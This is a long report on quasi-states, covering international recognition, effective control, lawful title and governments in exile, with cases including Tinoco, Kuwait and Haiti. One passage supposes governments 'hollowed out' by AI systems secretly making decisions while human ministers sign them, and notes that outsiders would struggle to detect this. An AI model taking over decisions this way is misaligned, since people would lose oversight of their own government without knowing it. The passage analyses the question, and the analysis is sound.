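# Quasi-states that keep international recognition after losing effective control

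## What recognition is, and how it can part from control

The political scientist Robert H. Jackson used the word "quasi-state" for a state that exists because other states recognize it, not because its government can rule. It has a seat at the United Nations and embassies abroad, and its ministers can sign treaties, but nobody obeys them across much of the country. Somalia, whose central government collapsed in 1991, is the usual example. Scholars have argued since the early 1980s about why such states last. A new form of this question would arise if AI systems came to make a government's decisions while its human officials kept their posts, but hardly anyone has written directly about this case.

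### States and governments

Recognizing a state means accepting that a country exists as a legal person with rights and duties, while recognizing a government means accepting that a particular group may act for that state. When Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, other countries had to decide whether there was a new state. Some 51 of them had recognized it by mid-October, according to Talmon's *Recognition of states and governments in international law* (2008). For China after 1949, the question was which government could act for the country. The United States refused for thirty years to recognize the Communist government in Beijing, but neither side doubted that China existed as a state.

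Lawyers usually define a state by starting with the *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty between governments in the Americas known as the Montevideo Convention. Under Article 1, a state should have a defined territory, people who live there permanently, a government, and the ability to conduct relations with other states. Recognition is not on the list, and under Article 3 a state's political existence does not depend on it. Under Article 4, a state's rights do not depend on its power to exercise them, so a country that cannot police its own border has the same legal rights as one that can.

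Talmon would drop the fourth criterion, the capacity to enter into relations with other states, because he thinks a country has this capacity only if it is already a state. That leaves the three elements that the jurist Georg Jellinek set out in 1900: a population, a particular territory and an effective public authority. The dispute over what recognition does is more than a century old. On the constitutive view, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognize it. The declaratory view, which Talmon reports is now widely accepted, holds that an entity is a state as soon as it meets the criteria, and that recognition merely confirms this.

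Lawyers presume that a state continues to exist when its government collapses, although on a strict reading of the declaratory view it should cease to exist because it no longer meets the criteria. This is called the presumption of continuity. *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) quotes the British jurist Ian Brownlie, who held that civil strife or a breakdown of order does not affect the legal personality of an existing state. In effect, a state has to meet the Montevideo criteria to come into existence but not to remain a state. Article 6 of the Convention is consistent with this, since it makes the recognition of a state unconditional and irrevocable, but in practice several countries that recognized Kosovo have since withdrawn their recognition.

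Governments have less protection, at least in principle. Talmon holds that effective control over a state's territory is the only legal criterion for recognizing an authority as its government. He allows two exceptions, both for governments in exile. Other states may keep recognizing a government that a foreign occupier has driven out, or one whose replacement came to power in breach of international law.

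### How recognition shows itself

It can be hard to tell whether one government recognizes another, partly because the word "recognition" is ambiguous. According to Talmon, it may express a willingness to enter into official relations, an opinion about legal status, or both. In December 1991, European foreign ministers adopted guidelines that made recognition of the new states in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union depend on conditions including democracy, minority rights and respect for existing borders. Talmon reads these as political conditions for dealing with the new states. He thinks they added nothing to the definition of a state and assumed that the applicants were already states. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, urges similar caution over the Taliban, because talk of "recognition" often concerns legitimacy, human rights or the exchange of diplomats rather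 than whether a group actually governs.

Some governments announce which foreign governments they recognize, as Britain did until 1980. Since then, Britain has formally recognized only states, and outsiders have to infer its view of a foreign government from whether the two have no dealings, limited dealings, or government-to-government dealings. The United States also usually makes no formal announcement about governments, but it makes exceptions for political reasons. Both practices resemble the Estrada doctrine, under which a state responds to a change of regime abroad by keeping or withdrawing its diplomats without comment. Talmon argues that such states still recognize governments and have only stopped announcing it. When two groups claim to be the government of the same country, everyone who deals with that country still has to choose between them.

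A state can therefore recognize another through its conduct, without a declaration. Under Article 7 of the Montevideo Convention, recognition of a state may be tacit, following from any act that implies the intention to recognize it. Sending and receiving ambassadors is the classic case. President Washington recognized the revolutionary government of France by receiving its ambassador, as Justice Anthony Kennedy recalled in his opinion in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, excerpted by the National Constitution Center. At the time of the American founding, according to the US Supreme Court's syllabus in that case, people considered receiving an ambassador tantamount to recognizing the sovereignty of the sending state. At the UN, the corresponding sign is the acceptance of a government's credentials, the documents that name its delegates. The General Assembly has the final say on whether to accept them.

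English and American judges treat an official statement of recognition by their own government as conclusive, while continental European and international courts treat such statements only as evidence. According to Talmon, recognition may determine whether a foreign government can sue, whether its officials have immunity, and whether it can recover state property. A government that has lost its capital may therefore still be able to gain access to the country's assets abroad, if the foreign ministry of the state where they are held continues to deal with it.

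### Control, statehood and title

Effective control is the ability to make and enforce decisions over a state's territory and population. Jackson and Rosberg defined it as the ability to "pronounce, implement, and enforce commands, laws, policies, and regulations". They put commands first because many African rulers of the time governed by decree, and a definition built around a legislature would have excluded them.

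From this they drew the distinction between empirical and juridical statehood, which much of the later debate relies on. *Sovereignty and underdevelopment* (Jackson and Rosberg, 2008, reprinting a 1986 article) describes empirical statehood as a political structure with enough authority and power to govern a defined territory and its people. Juridical statehood is a legal status that other states grant and uphold. Transkei and Lesotho, two enclaves in southern Africa, show how far the two can differ. Transkei was a "homeland" that South Africa's apartheid government had declared independent, and Jackson and Rosberg judged it as much an empirical state as some other territories on the continent, but no country except South Africa recognized it. Lesotho, a former British territory that South Africa also surrounds, was recognized and therefore had full membership of international society.

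Jackson and Rosberg divide a modern state's control into two parts, using terms from the philosopher Michael Oakeshott. The "office of authority" is the right to govern, and the "apparatus of power" is the machinery that does the governing. A government may have plenty of one and little of the other. Other states and a country's own citizens can also disagree about whether its government has the right to govern. In Idi Amin's last years in power, other states saw Uganda's government as legitimate but its own citizens did not. In Jackson and Rosberg's reading, the early Soviet government was legitimate to its citizens but not to other states.

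Title is a claim to be the government based on a constitution, an election or popular will rather than on control. It matters most when its holder has lost control of the country. After a coup in Haiti in 1991, other states continued to treat the ousted constitutional government as Haiti's government until 1994, although its rivals held the territory. Pavlopoulos (2024), in *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status*, counts this as the first time that states agreed on the constitutional claimant against a rival in effective control. He argues that later practice turned this into a rule, which is hard to reconcile with Talmon's single criterion. Talmon still saw limits on whom states could choose. In an earlier essay, *Who is a legitimate government in exile?* (1999), he argued from state practice that an exiled authority must meet at least some minimum criteria before other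 states will call it legitimate.

### Two opposite meanings of "quasi-state"

Jackson uses "quasi-state" for recognized states that lack the capacity to govern, but the word is often used in the opposite sense. Kolstø (2006), in *The Sustainability and Future of Unrecognized Quasi-States*, reserves it for territories that have declared independence but lack international recognition, such as Abkhazia, Northern Cyprus and Somaliland. These territories want recognition and have the capacity to govern, to varying degrees.

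Kolstø used "quasi-state" for the unrecognized territories partly because a growing number of authors already did. Jackson's use of the term had never caught on outside the specialist literature, since journalists and politicians preferred "failed state". Kolstø also wanted to show what recognized but ineffective states and unrecognized territories have in common. Both are at the margins of the state system, and the first often gives rise to the second, when a recognized government grows too weak to hold a province and the local elite declares it independent. To distinguish the two, he calls the recognized but ineffective ones "Jacksonian quasi-states". Riegl (2010), in *Terminologie kvazistátů*, a Czech survey of the terminology, proposes using "quasi-state" for both, and traces the word to a 1988 work of political geography that applied it to places as varied as Andorra, the Vatican, Taiwan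 and Transkei.

From here on, this report uses "quasi-state" in Jackson's sense and calls the unrecognized territories "de facto states", the political scientist Scott Pegg's term. Many of them are weaker than the name suggests. Kolstø argues, against Pegg, that the typical de facto state has a weak economy and weak institutions, and survives through military spending, local loyalty, the help of an outside patron and the weakness of the state it left.

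### Three ways to lose control

A government can lose control because nobody governs, because a rival governs, or because its officials stay in office while someone or something else makes the decisions.

Nobody governs where the apparatus of power has broken down and no single organization has replaced it. Jackson and Rosberg wrote that parts of Chad and Uganda were not under the continuous control of any permanent political organization. Somalia after 1991 is the standard example of this collapse. The office of authority may also be vacant, leaving other states with a country to recognize but no obvious person to receive as its ambassador.

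When a rival to the recognized government controls territory, the decision foreign governments face depends on whether the rival wants to form a new state or govern the existing one. The secessionists in Biafra, which tried to leave Nigeria, and in Katanga, which tried to leave the Congo, held an effective monopoly of force over large territories for extended periods. Foreign governments had to decide whether to recognize each territory as a new state. The Taliban, who took Kabul in 2021, sought to govern the existing Afghan state, so the issue is whether to recognize them as its new government.

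The remaining case is the hollowed-out government, whose officials keep their posts and their authority to sign while others make the decisions. The public may notice little change, since the ministries stay open and the police enforce the law. Such a government can no longer decide what its laws will be, but on Jackson and Rosberg's wording it has arguably lost no control, because it still pronounces laws and its officials still carry them out.

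International lawyers know this situation mainly as the "puppet" government. Pavlopoulos holds that a government must be autonomous, by which he means that it must not be subordinate to a foreign entity. The bar for proving subordination is usually high. Lawyers presume that a government is autonomous, even one that takes office by constitutional means during an enemy occupation, and foreign influence over its decisions does not overturn the presumption. It takes systematic outside control that overbears the government's own decision-making, permanently and over a wide range of matters. (For a government with no constitutional claim that comes to power under occupation or through an unlawful invasion, the presumption runs the other way.)

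The Vichy government in wartime France shows how long doubt can last about whether a government is a foreign puppet. Philippe Pétain received his powers from the existing French authorities in 1940, after the German invasion, and many states accepted his government as the government of France for some time. Canada withdrew its recognition only after the men it described as in "nominal control" ordered French forces to resist the Allied troops sent to help liberate the country. In Canada's view, the order made it perfectly clear that France had only a German puppet government.

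A government would be hollowed out in the same sense if its ministers kept signing decisions that AI systems had in fact made. This is an inference from the definition. The autonomy requirement, as Pavlopoulos words it, concerns subordination to a foreign entity, and his examples involve foreign powers, so it is far from clear that it would cover software a government had adopted for itself. Such a change would also be harder to detect. An embassy would almost certainly notice if the government it is accredited to collapsed or a rival took over the presidential palace, but it could easily miss a change in who drafts the decisions, and might have little reason to look for one. Does recognition survive each of these losses of control, and why?

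## The view that other states keep weak states in existence

The best-known explanation for why weak states last is that other states uphold them. Jackson and Rosberg argued this in 1982 about sub-Saharan Africa. Governments there were among the weakest in the world, and several had lost control of large areas during civil wars. Yet since independence no African state had broken up, and no neighbour had taken territory from one by force.

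### A test that several African states failed

Jackson and Rosberg started from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state as an organization that claims a monopoly of force over a territory and its people. A national government that holds this monopoly governs a state. If a rival drives it out of a region and sets up a monopoly there, the rival has acquired the essential characteristic of a state. If several groups fight over a territory and none can hold it permanently, the result under Weber's approach is "statelessness".

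By this test, Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) had all stopped being states at one time or another. In 1981 the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda could not claim a monopoly of force. But all seven kept their borders and membership of international society. The rebel regions of Biafra and Katanga passed the test, but neither became a state.

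Jackson and Rosberg analysed this weakness using Oakeshott's distinction between the office of authority and the apparatus of power. They thought that in most of these countries authority belonged to the ruler personally and the office had little standing. Soldiers carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries between 1958 and the summer of 1981. The apparatus of power was short of money and reliable staff. According to one estimate, Zaire's governing elite misappropriated as much as 60 percent of the national budget each year. When rebels based in Angola invaded the country's copper-rich Shaba province in 1977 and again in 1978, the army could not stop them, and President Mobutu had to call on Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States. Poverty made all this worse. In 1978, 22 African economies had a national product below $250 per person.

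Weak states varied greatly in capacity. Kenya's government was more effective than Uganda's, and Ivory Coast had a far better administration than Zaire, but all four survived as sovereign states. Capacity therefore could not explain their survival. The survivors shared a legal status that Buganda, a kingdom inside colonial Uganda, never obtained. Its leaders declared independence in 1960, but no other state recognized the declaration, and Buganda remained a region of Uganda.

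Jackson and Rosberg thought the map of Africa could change, but was unlikely to do so without the consent of the governments concerned. In 1981, for example, The Gambia called in Senegalese troops to put down an armed rebellion, and its shaken government then agreed to a confederation with Senegal.

### Why governments upheld the rule

Legal status protects a state only if other governments respect it, and Jackson and Rosberg gave four reasons why they did. One was Pan-Africanism, the belief that Africans shared a political cause against colonial rule. The colonial borders were arbitrary, but the colonies were the only units in which Africans could win independence, so most politicians came to regard all of them as legitimate. The Organization of African Unity, which African governments founded in 1963, accepted the inherited frontiers. When Somali nationalists claimed part of Kenya at the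 organization's founding meeting, the Kenyan delegation replied that Somalis who disliked living in Kenya were free to leave, but that the land would stay Kenyan.

Governments also had a selfish reason to respect each other's borders. Many faced groups at home that might try to secede with help from abroad, so each gained if all of them left the borders alone. Jackson and Rosberg compared this to Hobbes's argument that insecure people will accept a common authority. On their account, weakness made governments afraid of invasion, and that fear led them to support the rules. Tanzania's army invaded Uganda and overthrew Idi Amin in 1979, and rebels twice crossed into Zaire, which counts against the objection that African armies were simply too weak to conquer anyone.

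The rest of the world supported the same rules. Many international organizations, including the UN and the Commonwealth, already existed when African countries became independent. When a country joined one, the other members acknowledged its existence and its right to be free from interference. African governments used these memberships, sometimes with considerable skill, to obtain money and other benefits.

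Finally, outside powers rarely intervened against a government's wishes. When Somalia seized Ethiopian territory in 1977, the Soviet Union switched its military support from Somalia to Ethiopia. Ethiopian forces, with Soviet and Cuban help, then drove the Somalis out but did not invade Somalia. Jackson and Rosberg attributed most exceptions to regimes that were already outcasts, namely South Africa, white-ruled Rhodesia and Portugal under its dictatorship. They found it harder to explain the interventions by France, which restored a government in Gabon in 1964 and removed one in the Central African Republic in 1979. They noted that France had a treaty with the Gabonese government and that other African states appeared to have tacitly accepted the 1979 operation.

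This part of the argument is weaker than the part about Weber's test. The four conditions all held at once across a single region, so the African record cannot show which mattered most. The answer affects how far the theory extends. If governments upheld the borders mainly because they feared secession at home, governments without that fear might behave differently. Explaining each exception after the event also makes the theory hard to refute.

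Jackson and Rosberg did not think the results were good for Africans. Other states could send money, equipment and advisers, but they would have to interfere in a sovereign government's internal affairs to make sure it used them properly. International support could therefore keep corrupt and incompetent governments in power. Jackson and Rosberg's main example was Zaire. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst later proposed withdrawing recognition from some failed states.

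### Sovereignty without the capacity to govern

In *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory* (1987), Jackson turned this explanation of African borders into a theory of sovereignty. Negative sovereignty is the right not to be interfered with, which former colonies acquired through the right of self-determination. Positive sovereignty is the capacity for effective and civil government, which many of them had yet to develop. Jackson described these countries as "independent largely by international courtesy".

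He concluded that two standards of statehood coexisted. The traditional standard of the North required a state to show that it could govern, while the new standard of the South entitled a former colony to statehood whether or not it could. He thought the rules arguably favoured weak states for the first time in modern international history.

Jackson (1990) argued in *States and Quasi-States*, the opening chapter of his book, that weakness used to endanger a country's independence but now gave it a claim to international assistance. Weak states had always existed, but other states had changed what they expected and allowed. Other states could easily grant sovereignty, but they could not readily supply the capacity to govern, because building a state takes a long time and has to happen from within.

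In a note to the 1987 article, Jackson drew a related distinction between entitlement and empowerment. Empowerment is what a state can do, which varies by degree, while entitlement is a right that a state either has or lacks. This helps explain why recognition does not shrink as control shrinks. A government that loses half its territory loses much of its power, but its country keeps its full UN membership.

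Jackson challenged the realist school of international relations, which explains state behaviour mainly by power, by arguing that law and morality could sometimes operate independently of power. He anticipated that sceptics would point to the American interventions in Grenada and Libya and the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. He answered that the United States had justified the Grenada operation partly by a request from neighbouring Caribbean states, and that most of the world condemned it anyway. He added that much of the world saw Libya as an outcast, and that the Soviet Union also claimed to have been invited, though he conceded that it had evidently installed the government that issued the invitation.

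The Afghan case only partly supports his theory. The Soviet leaders apparently thought they needed an invitation, which suggests that the rule had some force, but they were able to obtain one by changing the government. A rule that requires a government's consent does little to protect a country when someone else controls that government's decisions.

### The presumption of continuity

Lawyers reach much the same result through the presumption of continuity. They present it as a rule, whereas Jackson and Rosberg tried to explain why governments follow it. The jurist James Crawford, whom Jackson quotes, wrote that a state is "not a fact in the sense that a chair is a fact". He compared it to a treaty, both being a legal status that rules attach to certain circumstances. If he is right, the rules can also preserve that status after the circumstances change.

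Under international rules, some former colonies gained statehood before they had an effective government. *The statehood of 'collapsed' states in Public International Law* (Moscoso de la Cuba, 2011) compares Finland after 1917 with the Congo in 1960. Finland declared independence from Russia during revolution and foreign intervention. A commission of jurists appointed by the League of Nations later found that it had certainly not become a state until its authorities could assert themselves throughout the country without foreign troops. The Congo at independence had secessionist movements and two factions that each claimed to be the lawful government. Crawford wrote that "anything less like effective government it would be hard to imagine". Yet many states recognized the Congo, and the UN admitted it without dissent.

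According to Moscoso de la Cuba, the principle of self-determination had changed. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that a lack of political or economic preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying a colony's independence. So the rule that a new state must meet the Montevideo criteria before the presumption protects it did not apply to all new states in the same way.

The most authoritative recent statement on the continuity of states comes from the International Court of Justice, in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. The General Assembly's question was about states' legal obligations and did not mention statehood. But according to Syla and Kent's *Statehood in the Climate Crisis* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), 33 states and seven international organizations raised the subject, many out of concern for island countries that the sea may cover. Several participants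 wanted a "strong presumption" that a country remains a state even after it has lost all its land and its population has been displaced.

The International Court of Justice reported that argument and then gave its own view in one sentence, saying that for an established state, losing "one of its constituent elements would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". This cautious wording implies that statehood might sometimes end, but the Court did not explain when. It referred to the loss of one element, whereas a submerged country would probably lose its population and much of its government's work as well as its territory. The Court also did not list the elements, though Syla and Kent think it almost certainly meant the Montevideo criteria.

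The sentence also has limited legal weight. *Is Montevideo Sinking?* (Corneo and Scherer, Verfassungsblog, 2025) points out that the Court gave no reasons for it and left it out of the operative part, which formally answers the Assembly's questions. The opinion as a whole is not binding, as IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* notes, although it carries considerable authority.

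Syla and Kent give two possible readings of the Court's sentence. The Court may only have restated the conventional view that a state does not easily lose its status, or it may have extended the presumption to countries that disappear under the sea. The context favours the broader reading, because the sentence directly follows the argument about lost territory. But the sentence does not mention the sea, and two judges complained that the Court should have been clearer. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the sentence as leaving open the possibility that some states need not keep meeting the Montevideo criteria.

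Judge Tomka was the main critic on the Court. He rejected the idea that the criteria for statehood apply only when a state is created, and he saw no established practice for a country without land. He observed that earlier cases of continuity involved different situations, such as the temporary loss of an effective government. His objection does little to weaken the case for ordinary quasi-states, because the earlier cases covered the loss of a government. But those losses were temporary, and Somalia after 1991 would test how long a loss of government can last and still count as temporary.

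Judge Aurescu wanted the Court to go further. Syla and Kent report his view that losing a constituent element cannot affect a state's membership of international organizations, including the UN. Corneo and Scherer add that he would require other states to keep recognizing a submerged country.

The General Assembly has since moved closer to his position. On 20 May 2026 it adopted a resolution on the opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions, according to IISD. ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre, notes that the resolution first repeats the Court's cautious wording and then affirms the "continuity of statehood in the face of sea-level rise" without that qualification. No state has yet been submerged, so it is unclear how governments would act. If they continue to treat a submerged country as a state, they will create the practice that Tomka could not find. African governments similarly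 made colonial boundaries permanent by agreeing to respect them.

### Criticisms of the theory

Siba Grovogui and other postcolonial critics object to the term "quasi-state". They argue that it measures former colonies against a European ideal and treats any difference as a deficiency. Some of the history that Jackson and Rosberg recount in *Sovereignty and underdevelopment* supports them. In the 1930s about 4,500 colonial officials governed more than 18 million people in French Africa, and fewer than 1,400 governed 20 million in Nigeria. The colonial powers needed only enough force to dominate African societies. They had agreed not to fight each other over Africa, so they did not equip the colonies to defend their borders. The states that emerged from these colonies therefore never had the capacity that the term implies they lack.

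Judging African countries by the European standard also means comparing them only with the European states that survived. By Jackson and Rosberg's figures, the number of independent political units in Europe fell from about 200 in 1648 to fewer than 50 in 1900, as stronger states absorbed weaker ones.

Jackson and Rosberg were aware of part of the problem. They called Brownlie's idea of effective government, which stresses legislatures, "somewhat Eurocentric", and warned against expecting African states to develop as European ones had. Their main argument also does not depend on the label, because someone who prefers "recognized states with little control" still has to explain why African borders held.

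The criticism is stronger against Jackson's claim that the North and South have separate standards. That claim fits the admission of new states fairly well, as the contrast between Finland and the Congo shows, but it fits the survival of existing states less well, because the presumption of continuity covers any established state, including one under foreign military occupation. The same presumption seems to apply to all states, although weak states need it more often.

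Another criticism is that the theory explains the survival of states much better than that of governments. The countries whose borders never moved had more than 41 coups in 23 years. When Tanzania's army overthrew Amin, Uganda lost its ruler but no territory. Jackson and Rosberg could reply that they had set out to explain only why states persist. Their account also shows how recognition helps whoever is in office, since a recognized government can receive aid and legitimately ask foreign troops for help, as Mobutu did. That makes the office worth fighting over, but if two groups claim it, the theory cannot predict which of them other states will accept.

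The theory is similarly incomplete for governments that have lost effective control. It implies that the state would survive, but Jackson and Rosberg did not address whether other countries would go on accepting its ministers as the government.

The theory may also describe only one period. Jackson and Rosberg wrote after about 25 years of African independence, and they hedged their main findings with phrases such as "to date" and "so far". Pan-Africanism was then an active movement, and much of southern Africa was still under white rule or had only just escaped it. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, European governments refused to recognize most African political systems as states and colonized them.

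Later events have not refuted the theory, however. Eritrea became independent in 1993 and South Sudan in 2011, but both had the consent of the governments they were leaving, the exception that Jackson and Rosberg allowed. The 2026 vote in the General Assembly also suggests that support for the continuity of existing states now reaches well beyond Africa and the politics of decolonization. The other half of Jackson's account, in which weakness entitles a state to help from richer ones, depends on what those richer states are willing to pay for, and they could stop paying without withdrawing recognition.

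## The views that recognition should follow control or lawful title

Jackson and Rosberg explained why weak states survive, but when two groups claim to be the government of such a state, other countries still have to choose between them. International lawyers have proposed two rival rules for choosing. Under the first, the government is whoever effectively controls the country. Under the second, it is whoever has lawful title, though supporters of this rule disagree about whether title depends on international law, the will of the people or the country's own constitution.

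### The control test

Hersch Lauterpacht, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, gave the classic statement of the control test in *Recognition in International Law* (1947). He thought states had a legal duty to recognize a government, however it had come to power, if most of the population habitually obeyed it and it had a reasonable prospect of lasting.

The test favours incumbents during a civil war. Most states kept recognizing the Spanish Republic after Franco's forces had taken most of the country, and recognized his government only after he had won. According to Pavlopoulos, a challenger with a rival must have consolidated control of a substantial majority of both the territory and the population. Holding the capital helps but is unlikely to be enough. The population does not have to approve of the new rulers, although widespread resistance may suggest that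 they will not last.

The best-known application of the test is the Tinoco arbitration. According to the award, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), as published by the United Nations, Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, overthrew President Alfredo González in January 1917. Tinoco called an election, introduced a new constitution and ruled until August 1919, when he left the country, and his government fell the next month. His successors restored the old constitution, and their Congress passed a Law of Nullities that cancelled every contract the executive had made with private persons under Tinoco, along with some of the currency he had issued.

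This hurt two British companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998 notes of 1,000 colones each, which were now worthless, and the Central Costa Rica Petroleum Company lost the right to explore for oil. Britain took up their claims, and the two countries agreed to let William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, decide the case alone.

Britain argued that Tinoco's government had been the only one in Costa Rica for more than two and a half years and had administered the whole country peacefully with the people's acquiescence. Costa Rica replied that his government had violated the constitution of 1871, so its contracts were void. It added that Britain had never recognized Tinoco and so could not claim that he had the power to bind his successors.

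Taft agreed with Britain on both points. According to Casebriefs, a website of case summaries for law students, he held that a government that has established itself and rules peacefully need not conform to the previous constitution, and that other states' refusal to recognize it does not change its status. Non-recognition could have been evidence that Tinoco lacked control, but according to New Jurist's *The Cracks of Peaceful Regime Change*, Taft gave it less weight because the states that withheld recognition had objected to how Tinoco came to power, not to how much of the country he governed.

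Britain nevertheless lost both claims. The oil concession violated Tinoco's own constitution. According to the law report reproduced in Probe International's *Great Britain v. Costa Rica* (1988), the bank's transactions were unusual and "full of irregularities", and took place after Tinoco had lost his popularity. So a ruler in control could bind the state, but those who dealt with him still had to show that they had made a proper bargain with a government.

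The main argument for the control test is that a state needs a government able to keep its promises. Taft relied on the American jurist John Bassett Moore, who wrote that foreign powers deal with the existing government once it seems likely to last and able to meet its obligations at home and abroad. Moore also stressed that the state remains bound when its government changes. After Napoleon fell, for example, the restored French monarchy compensated foreigners for losses his government had caused. If every coup voided a country's contracts, foreigners could not safely lend to it or sign treaties with it, and its citizens would suffer too.

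On this view, recognition depends on whether a government is able to keep the state's promises, not on whether it is willing. Pavlopoulos reports that Lauterpacht found little acceptance in state practice for a rule that new rulers must be willing to obey international law, and Pavlopoulos thinks this is still true. A government that breaks a treaty makes its state responsible for the breach but remains the government.

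The control test also spares foreign officials from interpreting another country's constitution. If they recognized only constitutional governments, a government created by revolution could never become lawful, however long it lasted or however much support it had. Many states that now insist on constitutional rule began with a revolution.

### Herbst's proposal to decertify states

Lauterpacht and Taft applied the control test to governments, and in the late 1990s Jeffrey Herbst proposed something similar for states. He argued that other countries should stop pretending that every African state exercised sovereign authority over its territory, and should "decertify" those that had plainly failed to do so for a long time. He modeled this on the American practice of decertifying governments that did not cooperate against the drug trade. A decertified state would lose some of the privileges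 of sovereignty, including aid, and other countries would be freer to deal with whoever actually provided order, even in a breakaway region.

The proposal addresses Jackson and Rosberg's complaint that recognition can keep bad governments in power. If rulers could lose their country's status by failing to govern it, they would have a reason to govern it better.

No international body adopted a procedure for decertification. To join the UN, a state must be able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations, but the Charter does not provide for removing a member that later becomes unable to do so. The General Assembly can expel a member only for persistently violating the Charter's principles, and only if the Security Council recommends it.

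Governments also had little reason to create such a procedure. Those that feared secession at home would have been voting for a rule that others might use against them, and most lawyers would have objected that it contradicted the presumption of continuity.

Taft could hold Costa Rica to Tinoco's promises only because Costa Rica remained the same state throughout. Decertifying a country would cast doubt on whether it was still the same state, and so on who owes its debts and must honour its treaties. The main argument for applying the control test to governments therefore counts against applying it to states.

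### Title under international law

The idea that a government needs lawful title is older than the control test. In the early nineteenth century, European monarchies held that a prince remained sovereign after losing his throne. In 1907 five Central American republics, including Costa Rica, agreed not to recognize a government that took power in one of them by coup or revolution until freely elected representatives had reorganized the country constitutionally. Pavlopoulos notes that other states did not generally follow this rule, and that the five had abandoned it by 1934.

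Later writers have had to explain why some exiled governments keep recognition and others never get it. *Who is a legitimate government in exile?* counted about 75 exiled groups that had claimed to be governments since 1914, and 41 of them had received recognition from at least one state. Talmon, who otherwise accepts the control test, derived four criteria from the reasons states gave.

For an exiled group to be recognized as a government, the state it claims to govern must exist in law. This is why no country recognizes the Dalai Lama's administration as the government of Tibet. Recognizing it would imply that Tibet was a sovereign state, and other governments regard Tibet as part of China.

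The group must also represent its people. Talmon presumes that a government driven out by an unlawful invasion represents its people, but a group that forms a new government abroad has to prove it. The Afghan Interim Government, which resistance leaders set up in Pakistan in 1989, gained recognition from only four states, partly because it excluded major factions. The presumption can also fail, as it did in 1920, when the Allies stopped recognizing the exiled king of Montenegro after their investigators had reported that nearly all Montenegrins wanted to join the new Yugoslavia.

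The next criterion, independence, is easier to satisfy because it allows some dependence on the host, and exiles almost always depend on their hosts. During the Second World War, the Czechoslovak government in London needed the British Treasury's approval to send a diplomatic mission abroad, but that did not make it a puppet.

The last criterion is that the government in control at home must result from a breach of international law. Talmon argues that without such a breach, recognizing exiles is unlawful interference in another country's affairs. He gives the example of Louis XIV, who in 1701 recognized the exiled son of James II as king of Great Britain. The English treated this as an insult and made it one of their main grounds for war.

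An invasion is the clearest breach of international law. Talmon's other examples are governments that foreigners install by supporting one side in a civil conflict, racist minority regimes, and colonial powers that forcibly deny a people self-determination. A coup by a country's own soldiers usually breaks only domestic law, so in his view other states should accept the new government once it has control. He would make an exception if the country had specifically promised by treaty to remain a democracy, but a general statement in favour of democracy would not be enough.

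On this view, a "legitimate" government in exile is one that meets the four criteria. It does not have to be democratic or even decent. Most states went on recognizing the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia after Vietnam invaded and drove it out in 1979, though more than a million people had died under its rule. Only Britain and Australia withdrew recognition. Talmon proposed changing the law so that a government guilty of atrocities on that scale would lose its status once it lost control.

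Pavlopoulos disputes the requirement that a government in exile must have been driven out by a breach of international law to keep its status. The governments of Belgium and Serbia kept their status in exile during the First World War, before international law prohibited the conduct that had driven them out. He thinks they kept it because they were the established constitutional governments and because their enemies' occupation regimes were not independent.

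### Title from the people or the constitution

The legal scholar Brad Roth held that a government's title comes from the will of the people, but on Pavlopoulos's account he still treated effective control as a "presumptive guide" to that will. Outsiders may presume that a population accepts a government it obeys, since they usually have no better evidence. An election can supply better evidence. If officially invited international monitors were present, or the opposition won by a huge margin, the result might show unmistakably that the people had rejected their rulers, and other states could then disregard the rulers' control.

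Roth admitted that state practice did not generally support this. In Burma in 1990, the opposition won a parliamentary election by a landslide, but the generals refused to hand over power, and other states kept treating the generals as the government. Some of the elected members formed a government in exile, but no state recognized it. In 2010 Roth wrote that effective control still played a crucial role and that democratic legitimacy would probably matter only case by case.

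Pavlopoulos argues for a stricter rule based on constitutions. He holds that since the early 1990s, a claimant with a valid claim under the country's constitution has been its government in international law for as long as it maintains that claim, even if a rival controls the whole country and the claimant has never held power. An unconstitutional group can become the government only if it is autonomous, has effective control and faces no constitutional rival.

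Pavlopoulos bases this on each state's freedom to choose its own government. A constitution is the most direct evidence of that choice, so other states should turn to control only when no constitutional claimant remains. Elections count when they settle who holds office under the constitution. In Ivory Coast in 2010 and The Gambia in 2016, the sitting president lost an election and kept control of the country, but other states accepted the winner. Pavlopoulos thinks these cases show the effect of the constitution rather than a general right to democracy, since other states have accepted many unelected governments.

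His theory explains more recent practice than the control test does, but some cases are hard to reconcile with it. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress with the army's backing. Congress impeached him and named a replacement, as the constitution allowed, but other states continued to recognize Fujimori. Pavlopoulos attributes this to the new rule not yet having settled. In October 1997, Denis Sassou-Nguesso overthrew the elected president of Congo-Brazzaville, Pascal Lissouba, with the help of about 3,500 Angolan soldiers, and other states soon recognized him. This fits the constitutional rule only if Lissouba had stopped claiming the presidency or his claim was no longer valid. The rule would be hard to refute if its supporters could always say afterwards that the loser had given up.

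### Three exiled governments that kept recognition

In Kuwait in 1990, Haiti from 1991 to 1994 and Sierra Leone in 1997 and 1998, the recognized government lost the capital but kept its country's UN seat.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and occupied Kuwait City. It announced a "Provisional Free Kuwaiti Government" and then annexed the country on 8 August. The Security Council called on states not to recognize any regime set up by the occupier and declared the annexation void. The emir's government fled to Saudi Arabia and continued to represent Kuwait at the UN. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out in February 1991, and the emir returned the next month.

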